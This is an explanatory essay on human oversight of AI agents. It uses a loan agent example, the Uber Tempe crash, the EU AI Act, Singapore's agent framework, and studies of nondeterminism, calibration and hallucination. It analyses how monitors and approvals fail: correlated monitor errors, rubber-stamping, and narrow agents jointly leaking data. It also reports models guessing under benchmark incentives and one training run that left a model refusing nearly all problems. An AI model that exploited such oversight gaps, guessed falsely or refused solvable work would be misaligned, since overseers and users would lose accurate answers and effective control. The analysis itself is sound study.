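Writers on oversight often describe a supervisor's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information and acts on it. A person in the loop has to act before each output takes effect. A person on the loop watches the system act by itself and can step in. People are out of the loop if nobody can step in before the action takes effect, although they may have set the system's limits beforehand and may read its logs later. Baum and Laux call a person in the loop a gate and a person on the loop a switch.

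Uses (a) and (b) keep the officer in the loop, but (c) can put her on the loop or leave her out of it. If the software approves loans all day and the money goes out at 5 p.m., an officer who watches the list of approvals is on the loop until 5. If she goes home at 4, nobody is on the loop for loans the software approves after that, even though its code hasn't changed.

Speed can have the same effect. If the software issues an approval every ten seconds, an officer who needs two minutes to check each one can check only one in twelve. She is nominally on the loop for the other eleven but cannot check them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists agents' speed as a risk because it makes unauthorised actions hard to catch before they do harm.

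For the negotiating agent in use (d), an officer is in the loop for changes to the amount but out of the loop for explanations of the terms.

### What takes the place of a signature

Permissions come first because they limit an agent even when nobody is monitoring it. IMDA recommends "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the tools and data it needs for its task. As a rule of thumb, people also shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. An officer who may lend up to €15,000 couldn't authorise an agent to lend €20,000. Where possible, the software around the agent should enforce the limit, rather than the agent's prompt. But fixed rules can't cover some risks. For example, no list of forbidden phrases will catch every misleading sales message, so the lender may need a second model to look for them.

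Permissions also block good actions, so the lender may prefer to let the agent propose some of them for an officer to approve. IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and letting users add their own conditions. It wants the request to be short and to make the risk clear. For example, the officer could see "Raise the loan to €20,000; default risk goes from 8% to 12%" instead of forty pages of conversation. If no officer is reachable, the software should refuse the action by default.

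Monitoring covers the actions an agent takes without waiting for human approval. Software can alert staff when an agent tries to open files it isn't allowed to see or behaves unusually. Logs let people reconstruct what happened. They should record the agent's actions as well as its explanations because, as IMDA warns, the reasoning a language model writes out may not accurately reflect why it acted.

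A stop button prevents an AI system from acting further but doesn't undo what it has already done. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act therefore requires a procedure that halts a high-risk system "in a safe state". Suppose an officer stops the loan agent after it has promised the applicant €10,000 but before it pays. It isn't obvious whether the safe state is to pay or withhold the money, so the lender needs to decide beforehand.

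Reversal is meant to undo what an agent has already done, but it often can't undo all the effects. Dayos, an automation company in an IMDA case study, sorts its internal IT requests by how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%. Reviewers later audit a sample of the first group, where Dayos considers every mistake correctable without lasting damage. That seems too confident, since the group includes requests for access. The company can withdraw access it gave the wrong person, but that person will still have read whatever they opened.

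### Errors over a long task

An officer who confirms one recommendation faces one possible error at a time. An agent may take a hundred steps between two contacts with a person: reading the file, looking up loan terms, running the default model, writing messages. If each step goes right with probability $p$, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that all $n$ steps go right is

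$$P = p^{\,n}, \qquad 0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes only about 37% of hundred-step tasks without an error. To reach 90%, it could make only about one error in a thousand steps instead of one in a hundred.

Both assumptions matter a great deal. Suppose that the agent, or some check around it, repairs a share $r$ of errors before they affect anything:

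$$P = \bigl(1 - (1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^{n}$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $n = 100$, repairing half the errors raises the chance of success from 37% to 61%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%. Good checks can therefore make a mediocre agent as reliable as a much better agent without checks.

Errors may also come in clusters. Suppose the agent misunderstands the lender's terms in 5% of negotiations and gets a fifth of the steps in those wrong, but makes no errors in the other 95%. The average is still one error per hundred steps, but 95% of negotiations are now flawless instead of 37%, and the rest contain about twenty errors each. Most applicants are better off, and the reviewer's work is easier because almost any sample of steps from a bad negotiation will contain an error.

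IMDA's safeguards include agents that monitor other agents, but a monitor catches fewer errors when its mistakes are correlated with those of the agent it checks. If the lender builds its monitor on the same language model as the negotiator, both may misread the same clause, and $r$ will be lowest for the errors that the negotiator tends to make.

Some errors cause others. IMDA gives the example of an invented inventory figure that leads later steps to order far too much or too little. In the loan case, suppose the agent reads the applicant's yearly income as €400,000 instead of €40,000 and decides to offer her a loan of €40,000. The default model then gives 6%, well below the threshold. With her real income, it gives 28%. A checker who looked only at the later steps would find nothing wrong, because each follows correctly from the false figure. The formula for $P$ does not measure how much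 worse the later steps make the result, because it counts the task as spoiled at the first error.

It also assumes that any error makes the whole task fail, although a spelling mistake in a message to the applicant harms nobody. So 37% is a poor forecast of how often real agents fail. The figure is more useful as a reason not to judge an agent by the quality of single steps, which is what an officer sees when she approves them one by one.

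### A supervisor who had stopped watching

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself when it struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency, so she was on the loop. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by America's National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the final seconds before the crash.

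| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detect the pedestrian, but the software never classifies her correctly |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would now have the pedestrian in view |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second |
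| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, but the software doesn't brake because braking can no longer prevent the crash |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

Uber had added the one-second delay so that the car wouldn't brake hard at false alarms and the operator could take over if the danger was real. But the car needed 2.1 seconds of maximum braking to stop. An operator who waited for the software to recognise the emergency would have been too late however fast they reacted. The operator could have prevented the crash only by watching the road continuously, and the NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

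The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and her phone was streaming a video throughout. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It also blamed the company's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. It found that the pedestrian's drug use and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed.

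Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. According to research cited by the NTSB, people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so making a system more reliable can make its human supervisor less effective. The board summarized the research as showing that humans are "very poor" at this kind of monitoring. The operator had completed the training and understood the system, so a lack of training was not the problem.

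The crash investigation showed that Uber relied on the operator to deal with emergencies while removing other protection. Uber had switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference, and about five months before the crash it had cut the crew from two operators to one. The cars had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The crash can't establish, as people sometimes argue, that partial autonomy is worse than either full autonomy or none, because one crash doesn't show how often each arrangement fails. A car with the same software and an empty driver's seat would also have hit the pedestrian.

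Several of the later remedies gave the car more autonomy. Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the delay and let its own software brake even if that would only soften an impact. It also restored the second operator, installed a camera that raises an alert when the operator looks away for several seconds, and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. This case complicates the simple argument that more autonomy requires more oversight, because a machine that acts without asking may be the safeguard when a person can't react in time.

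An officer who watches loan approvals scroll past is in a similar position, though she has more time for each one. If one approval in 500 is wrong, she will see hundreds of correct ones between errors. The lender shouldn't count her as a safeguard merely because she has a screen and a button.

### Approving by habit

Someone who approves an AI model's requests all day may stop reading them, so requiring a person's approval before the model acts may not restore effective oversight.

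Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers rare data on how people supervise agents at work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied its coding agent, Claude Code, and 998,481 actions that other companies' software took through Anthropic's public interface. To protect privacy, researchers had Claude classify the records and didn't read them directly. Claude Code asks users to approve every action by default, but they can turn that off.

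Newer users, with fewer than 50 sessions, switched off all approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

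The Decoder, a news site, took the less flattering view that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. The figures fit both accounts. New users can refuse a proposed action, but users who have switched approvals off can only interrupt, so interruptions should rise even if people pay no more attention. When Claude sorted the reasons for interruptions, about a third were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, so an interruption is weak evidence that somebody caught an error.

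The study doesn't measure approval by habit either, so a user who clicks "yes" fifty times without reading looks the same in its data as one who reads all fifty requests. If approvals were switched off, the lender would at least know that nobody was checking, whereas fifty unread approvals leave a record that looks like careful supervision.

IMDA suggests two signs that people are approving an agent's actions out of habit: how often they reject or change those actions, and how quickly they respond. Neither sign is conclusive. If one in a hundred of the loan agent's requests is bad, an officer who catches every bad request has the same rejection rate as one who rejects 1% of requests at random. To tell them apart, the lender would have to include some requests it knows are wrong and see which officer rejects them.

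Human oversight may improve when a system asks for approval less often. An officer has a reasonable chance of spotting four important requests among 20 a day, but a poorer chance among 400. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's case studies, can read files without asking but needs approval to change them, and that approval expires at the end of the session. Approval for a command can last for the whole project. This spares the user repeated requests, but one careless "yes" can cover many later actions, so CodeBuddy asks again if a later command of an approved type looks suspicious.

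Anthropic argues that lawmakers shouldn't require approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and its best evidence comes from programming, where people can run code to see whether it works. A lender, however, may not learn for a year that a loan was bad. Anthropic acknowledges that people may move away from step-by-step approval more slowly where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

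Anthropic's data also show that people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic treats such figures as upper limits because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Supervision therefore decreases on the longer tasks, where errors have the most room to accumulate. Agents partly make up for this by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Asking helps when the agent is unsure, but not when it has confidently made a mistake, such as misreading an applicant's income.

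### Much autonomy and few permissions

High autonomy needn't mean high risk. Like Feng and colleagues, IMDA distinguishes an agent's autonomy from what its tools and permissions let it do. In the same study, Anthropic had Claude score groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and the two scores often diverged.

| What the agents were doing | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
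| Routine checks on whether computer systems are working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Showing patients' medical records to users who request them | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving metallic sodium and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

These are a model's rough estimates, more useful for comparing activities than for measuring any one of them. Some of the actions may also have been simulated. The pattern still makes sense, because reactive chemicals are dangerous even when an agent follows instructions exactly, while a missed reminder rarely hurts anyone.

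The lender could run an agent unsupervised for ten hours overnight to search credit files for missed payments recorded twice and list them for the morning staff. If the agent can read the files but not change them or send anything out, the worst likely result is an inaccurate list. The agent would strengthen oversight by finding the faulty record that led the lender to refuse an applicant's loan.

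However, agents with small permissions can do more together than any of them can alone. Suppose a second agent answers customers' e-mails but can't open credit files. If the first agent passes it a summary of the night's work, customer data can leave the company even though neither agent could have leaked it alone. IMDA advises companies to use several narrow agents instead of one all-powerful agent, but also warns that agents that share information may pass sensitive data to less secure ones. The lender therefore has to check what its agents can do together.

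The third premise therefore needs an amendment. How much it matters to remove the person depends on how much the system can then do that nobody can undo. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Nearly half of the sample was programming work, so the 0.8% figure cannot be used to estimate the share for an agent that pays out loans.

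### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes autonomy one of three factors in how much oversight a high-risk system needs. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A lender could therefore justify much lighter supervision for the night-time search agent than for the negotiating agent, even if the two are equally autonomous.

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to monitor the system, override it and stop it, which a person on the loop can do. It doesn't generally require anyone to approve outputs one by one. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although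 a false match in those fields can lead to someone being detained.

The Article is weak on complacency. It requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" that they may over-rely on it. This is a modest aim, since the operator in Tempe knew her system well and still looked away. A regulator could also read "effectively overseen" as requiring oversight to work in practice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist would confirm that the lender's officers have a stop button. An experiment would give the officers bad loans and count how many they stop, which could reveal inattention like the Tempe operator's that a checklist would miss.

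None of this binds the lender yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those that assess credit. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 14 is in the second.

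### Singapore's more detailed advice

Singapore addressed AI agents sooner, through guidance rather than law. The government launched its framework in January 2026 and, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), intended it for organisations that build or buy agents. IMDA revised it in May after more than 60 companies commented.

| | Article 14 | Singapore's framework |
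|---|---|---|
| Force | Law, from December 2027 for credit assessment | Guidance |
| Subject | High-risk AI systems of every kind | Agents, mainly those built on generative AI |
| What determines the oversight | Risk, autonomy and context | Likelihood and severity of harm, including permissions and reversibility |
| Approval before an action | Only for remote biometric identification | For high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions |
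| Response to complacency | Overseers can remain aware of it | Staff training, and audits of override rates and response times |

IMDA acknowledges that people can't continuously watch everything agents do at scale. It describes four degrees of human involvement, adapted from Feng and colleagues' user roles, and says companies should choose among them according to risk. Bank of Singapore's case study is an example of a cautious choice. The bank uses agents to read clients' tax and company documents and draft a memo on where their wealth came from. The agents run only when a set workflow triggers them, and human reviewers check the drafts and make the decisions.

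The framework is much more practical than Article 14 but has gaps of its own. IMDA doesn't say how low an override rate has to be before it is suspicious, and the case studies are mostly companies' accounts of their own good practice.

For the negotiating agent, IMDA's voluntary text could be stricter than Article 14. IMDA counts making a payment as an irreversible action that may need approval, so an officer would confirm each loan before it was paid out. Under Article 14, the agent could pay out loans by itself if people could oversee it effectively and the oversight matched the risk. The lender might avoid having an officer confirm every loan by following another of IMDA's examples, in which an agent needs approval only for payments above a set amount. If the lender set that amount at €10,000, the agent could pay out the applicant's original loan without approval, but an officer would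 have to approve the €20,000 offer.

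## What makes an output probabilistic and how it can be tested

An officer who has to approve the €20,000 offer sees that the estimated risk of default has risen from 8% to 12%. To judge the offer, she needs to know what those estimates mean and how the lender has tested them.

"Probabilistic" describes how a system states or produces an output, either as a probability or through a random draw. "Prediction" describes what the output is about, an unknown value that the system estimates from known ones. "Decision" describes what happens with the output, a choice among actions that takes effect on someone.

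One output can be all three. Suppose the negotiating agent writes, "You should be able to repay this comfortably, so we are lending you €10,000." The software drew the words at random using the language model's probabilities. The first half of the sentence is an estimate of whether the applicant can repay, and the second half commits the lender to the loan.

| Output | Probabilistic? | Prediction? | Decision? |
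|---|---|---|---|
| "8%" on the officer's screen | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robodebt's average income for a fortnight | No | Yes | No, until the department raised a debt from it |
| Refusal under the age rule | No | No | Yes |
| Random choice of files for an audit | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agent's message | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The international AI vocabulary also treats some of these separately. Its Australian edition, Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 22989* (2023), has separate clauses for prediction, decision and action under the heading "From predictions to actions".

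### The EU's four categories of output

The AI Act and the OECD's definition of an AI system list the same four kinds of output: predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. According to the European Commission, each category "differs in its level of human involvement", and predictions need the least. But the Commission also describes decisions as fully automated, without any human intervention, so predictions cannot need less.

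The loan model shows why the ranking fails. In use (a), an officer looks at the 8% and decides everything else herself. In use (c), the same 8% leads to a payment that nobody reviews. The Commission may mean the human involvement needed to produce an output, rather than to act on it. But software can produce a recommendation or a decision without help, just as a model can compute the 8%, so on that reading the categories don't differ.

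The Commission's other remarks also weaken its claim. It notes that a recommendation becomes a decision if software applies it automatically, so the category depends on the system around the model. It accepts that content is technically a sequence of predictions or decisions, and lists it separately because generative AI has made it so common. The four categories are a useful checklist of what a system can produce. To find out how much people are involved, the lender has to look at what people do between the output and its effect.

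### The same score every time, but different words

The default model is probabilistic only in that its output is a probability, which expresses uncertainty about whether the applicant will repay. If the officer enters the same application tomorrow, the score will be 7.9% again.

A language model is usually probabilistic in how it produces its output as well. At each step the model gives every possible token a raw score $z_i$, and software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. A setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how much the draw favours the highest scores:

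$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the applicant asks the agent whether she may repay early without a fee. The possible first words of the answer are "Yes", "No" and "Usually", with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, so about a quarter of applicants who ask this question would be told "No", even though they all have the same contract. At 0.5, the probability of "Yes" rises to 87%. At zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring word, which is called greedy decoding.

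A tester who asks once will probably get "Yes" and move on. If the agent answers wrongly 10% of the time, there is still a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) that ten runs of the same question will all be right. Testers therefore have to repeat each question many times as well as ask many different ones.

Repeating a question can also reveal that a model is guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the model knows the answer, because a model can repeat a mistake. When they asked the same model how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the correct answer is 1.

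Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, so it ought to remove the variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that greedy decoding can still give different results from one run to the next. The reason is that computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, which makes the order of addition matter:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

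In the first sum, 0.1 is lost to rounding because the other number is so large. Inside a language model, the differences are usually tiny. But if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards may change.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a study from September 2025, traces differences between answers to the same request to the way servers batch requests. Servers group several users' requests together, and the software adds numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. The applicant's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service is, even though nothing in other people's messages reaches hers. For ordinary use of language models, the study rejects the common explanation that the differences arise because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.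 A server that processes exactly the same set of requests twice returns the same answers.

The Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses matched. The rewritten software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests in a separate trial with a smaller model.

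A second team, LMSYS, reports similar results in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), with up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials under normal settings and only one in a deterministic mode. But the variation doesn't always appear. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one prompt in five batch conditions. The output changed in only one of them, starting at the 58th token.

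Engineers can make random draws repeatable at higher temperatures by fixing the "seed", the number from which a computer generates them. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed does not prevent differences caused by rounding or batches, so a lender that wants identical answers has to address both.

An agent may not need to give identical answers. "Queens" and "New York City" can both correctly answer the same question, and an agent that always returns the same text can be wrong every time. If an applicant complains about a message, the lender can read the stored copy instead of recreating it. Repeatability matters more in testing, because without it an engineer can't easily tell whether a better result came from the latest fix or from a less busy server. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) cites evidence that this variation is large enough to invalidate benchmark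 results if testers ignore it.

### Counting defaults

If one applicant with an 8% score defaults, that is only slight evidence against the score. A default would multiply the odds that the true probability is 12% rather than 8% by 12/8, or 1.5, while repayment would multiply them by 88/92, or about 0.96. A single case can refute a probability only if the model gave 0% or 100%.

With many cases the evidence adds up. Of 1,000 applicants scored at 8%, about 80 should default. If they default independently of each other, the standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically strays by chance, is

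$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.08 \times 0.92} \approx 8.6$$

If a model predicts 80 defaults among 1,000 applicants, anything from about 63 to 97 is unremarkable. A count of 120 would be 40 too many, or 4.7 standard deviations, and if the model were correct, a count that high would occur less than once in 100,000 times. Among only 50 applicants, the same 12% rate would mean 6 defaults instead of the expected 4. That difference is about one standard deviation and is almost no evidence of an error. An officer who sees one file at a time can't detect this kind of error, so somebody has to collect the results.

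Independence is a strong assumption for loans, because a factory closure or a recession makes many borrowers default together. If a bad year raised the true default rate to 10%, 120 defaults would be only 2.1 standard deviations above the expected 100. The scores would still have been too low that year, but the lender should check for changes in the economy before looking for an error in the formula.

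Predictions are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Kalai and colleagues explain this with a weather forecaster, an example inspired by the statistician Philip Dawid. At a minimum, the forecaster's average prediction must match the share of days with rain. Dawid's stricter definition applies to each forecast value separately, so it must rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast and about 70% of those with a 70% forecast.

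Even the strict version is easy to satisfy in a useless way. If 8% of all applicants default, a lender that gives everyone a score of 8% is perfectly calibrated, and it has no idea whom to refuse. The Brier score also rewards a model for telling applicants apart. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment:

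$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. An applicant with an 8% score adds 0.0064 to the sum if she repays and 0.8464 if she defaults. If everyone gets 8% and 80 of 1,000 default, the Brier score is 0.0736. Suppose a better model gives 2% to 500 of these people and 14% to the other 500, and 10 people in the first group and 70 in the second default. This model is also calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.0700. The score falls only slightly, but a lender with a 9% threshold would now refuse the second group, which has 70 of the 80 defaults.

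The Brier score also gives a forecaster no reason to shade the truth. If the real probability is $q$ and the model states $p$, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the model, so the penalty is lowest when $p$ equals $q$. That term also makes Brier scores hard to compare across tasks. When defaults are very rare, even a poor model gets a low score.

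### What 300 clean tests can show

Some failures are so serious that the lender hopes to see none at all. Suppose that it runs 300 practice negotiations to check whether the agent ever promises a loan to someone whom the model would refuse, and that it finds no case. If the agent fails with probability $f$ in each independent test, the chance of 300 clean results is $(1-f)^{300}$. This drops to 5% when

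$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

The tests therefore rule out failure rates above about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, all 300 tests would pass less than one time in twenty. When every test passes, the upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests.

At 1,000 negotiations a day, a 1% failure rate would mean ten wrong promises a day, and the clean result is compatible with that rate. Rarer failures are even harder to rule out. Suppose the agent misplaces a decimal point once in 10,000 negotiations and pays out €100,000 instead of €10,000. A set of 300 tests would miss this error 97% of the time, and the lender would need about 30,000 clean tests to bound its rate at one in 10,000. Capping payments in the payment software would be better, because a cap works however rarely the agent fails.

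The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question reveal little about other questions. Testers who search for weaknesses with strange or hostile requests will find more faults, but the share of those requests that cause a failure doesn't show how often ordinary applicants will encounter one.

### Language models' confidence in their own answers

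People can ask a language model how likely its answer is to be right, then compare the stated probabilities with how often it is right. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, did this with unsolved mathematics. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. They removed those that were already solved or had no clear answer as worded, leaving 87. The model's average estimate was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found 9.

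The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every problem a probability of 50%. Selecting the problems this way probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because a model that keeps only problems it rates above 50% will tend to keep those it has overrated. But a shortfall of 45 solutions is too large for this to be reassuring, since the model had picked these problems as promising.

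The estimates were still useful for ranking. Of the 17 problems that the model rated at 75% or higher, it solved 4, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could sensibly start with the highest-rated problems. A lender could use an overconfident score to decide which files to read first, but it couldn't compare that score with a 9% threshold based on profits and losses, because that requires an accurate probability.

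Models do better on questions with four possible answers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 such questions to 15 models. Someone who guesses at random and states 25% each time can expect a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367 despite being one of the newest Google models in the study.

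ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, wasn't the best calibrated. This is thin support for separating accuracy from calibration, since the two leaders tie to three decimal places and the Brier score depends on accuracy as well. Their human volunteer provides a better argument. With internet access and one minute per question, the volunteer answered 70.5% correctly, against the Gemini model's 82.7%, and still achieved a Brier score of 0.105. Someone who gets more answers wrong can match that score only by knowing better which answers are doubtful. But this was one person, and another might have done much worse.

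Training affects a model's calibration. In the first stage, a language model learns to predict text under a penalty for misstated probabilities, similar to the one used for the default model. OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after this stage but much less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good answers.

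### Why models guess

Good calibration in the first stage doesn't prevent a model from inventing facts. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, so it can only learn each birthday from its training text. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on such errors under simplified assumptions. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model right after the first stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

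Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. A correct answer usually earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which a random guess among four choices earns a quarter of a point on average, so guessing is always a better strategy than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers who want a high rank therefore have a reason to build models that guess when they don't know the answer.

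Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If $p$ is the chance of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 90%, the penalty for a mistake is 9 points, and answering at 80% confidence has an expected score of −1 point.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) applies an equivalent rule and warns that the incentive doesn't ensure that a model knows its chance of being right. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), researchers used such penalties to train a model on problems of which it got 70% right. With a penalty of about 2.9 points, the model still answered 94% of them, partly because training raised its accuracy enough to make answering worthwhile. With a penalty of about 9.4, it refused to answer at least 99%,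 including every problem it had solved in all eight earlier attempts.

The larger penalty is close to the one Kalai and colleagues would set for a 90% target. The experiment shows that a developer who uses the penalty directly in training may get a model that no longer attempts to answer. This doesn't refute their proposal, which concerns how people grade tests.

Models also follow stated targets loosely. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) summarises earlier work in which large models abstained more as the target rose but didn't keep to it. GPT-4o, for example, declined 47% of the questions at a target of only 10%. In other studies, adding an "Unknown" option or an instruction to abstain changed behaviour more than the size of the penalty did. A lender that tells its agent to answer only when it is 90% sure should therefore check the confidence level below which the agent actually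 stops answering. Researchers can estimate this with a method from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which fits a curve to a model's answers and refusals to find the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer or decline.

Specialists disagree about whether hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce, are inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid them on all inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the Kalai paper, argues that they aren't inevitable because a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that looks up fixed questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know". That program never states a falsehood, but it would decline nearly everything people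 use a language model for. In practice, the lender has to choose how many questions to pass on to staff.

### Passing doubtful cases to people

The lender can use abstention to direct officers' time to the cases that need it. It could let software decide the clear applications and send everyone who scores between 7% and 11% to an officer. If 150 of the day's 1,000 applicants fall into that band and each file takes two minutes, officers need five hours to review them. A wider band catches more doubtful cases but leaves less time for each unless the lender hires more officers.

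A score can also be doubtful when it is far from the threshold. Suppose a man with no missed payments has spent 40 years in the same job and wants to borrow a quarter of his yearly income. The model's sum is −3.0 − 4.0 + 0.5 = −6.5, which gives a default probability of 0.15%. But if nobody in the training data had been in a job for more than 20 years, the lender has no evidence for that number. His score is too far from the threshold for the band to flag it, so the lender needs a separate check that flags inputs outside the range of its past loans.

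Conformal prediction is a more systematic way to decide when to abstain. It gives a set of possible outcomes instead of one, with a guarantee of how often the set will contain the true outcome. Suppose the lender has 999 loans with known outcomes that it kept out of training. For each loan, it calculates 1 minus the probability the model gave to what actually happened. If the model gave a loan an 8% chance of default, the result is 0.08 if the borrower repaid and 0.92 if they defaulted. A high value means the model gave the actual outcome a low probability.

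The lender sorts these values and takes the 950th smallest as its cut-off, because 950 is 95% of 1,000 (the 999 past borrowers plus the new applicant). For the new applicant, it forms a set of every outcome whose value is at or below the cut-off. If she resembles the past borrowers, so that her value is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, the set will contain the true outcome at least 95% of the time. This holds even for a poor model, although a poor model will produce more sets that contain both outcomes.

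If the cut-off is 0.88, the set includes "repays" for anyone with a default score up to 88% and "defaults" for anyone with a score of at least 12%. The applicant's request for €10,000 has a score of 7.9%, so her set contains only "repays" and the software can continue. At €20,000 her score is just over 12%, so the set contains both outcomes and the case goes to an officer.

The 95% guarantee is an average over all applicants, so it can hold even when the sets are wrong for most of the people who default. Suppose that, of 1,000 new applicants, 800 score below 12% and 50 of these default. The other 200, of whom 30 default, have both outcomes in their sets, so their sets can't be wrong. The sets are right for 950 of the 1,000 applicants, which meets the guarantee, but they cover only 30 of the 80 defaulters. The lender took the other 50 for safe borrowers. The lender can extend the guarantee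 to defaulters by calculating a separate cut-off from past defaults alone, but this sends more files to officers.

The guarantee also fails if new applicants differ from the old ones, for example because the economy has changed.

### What an average can hide

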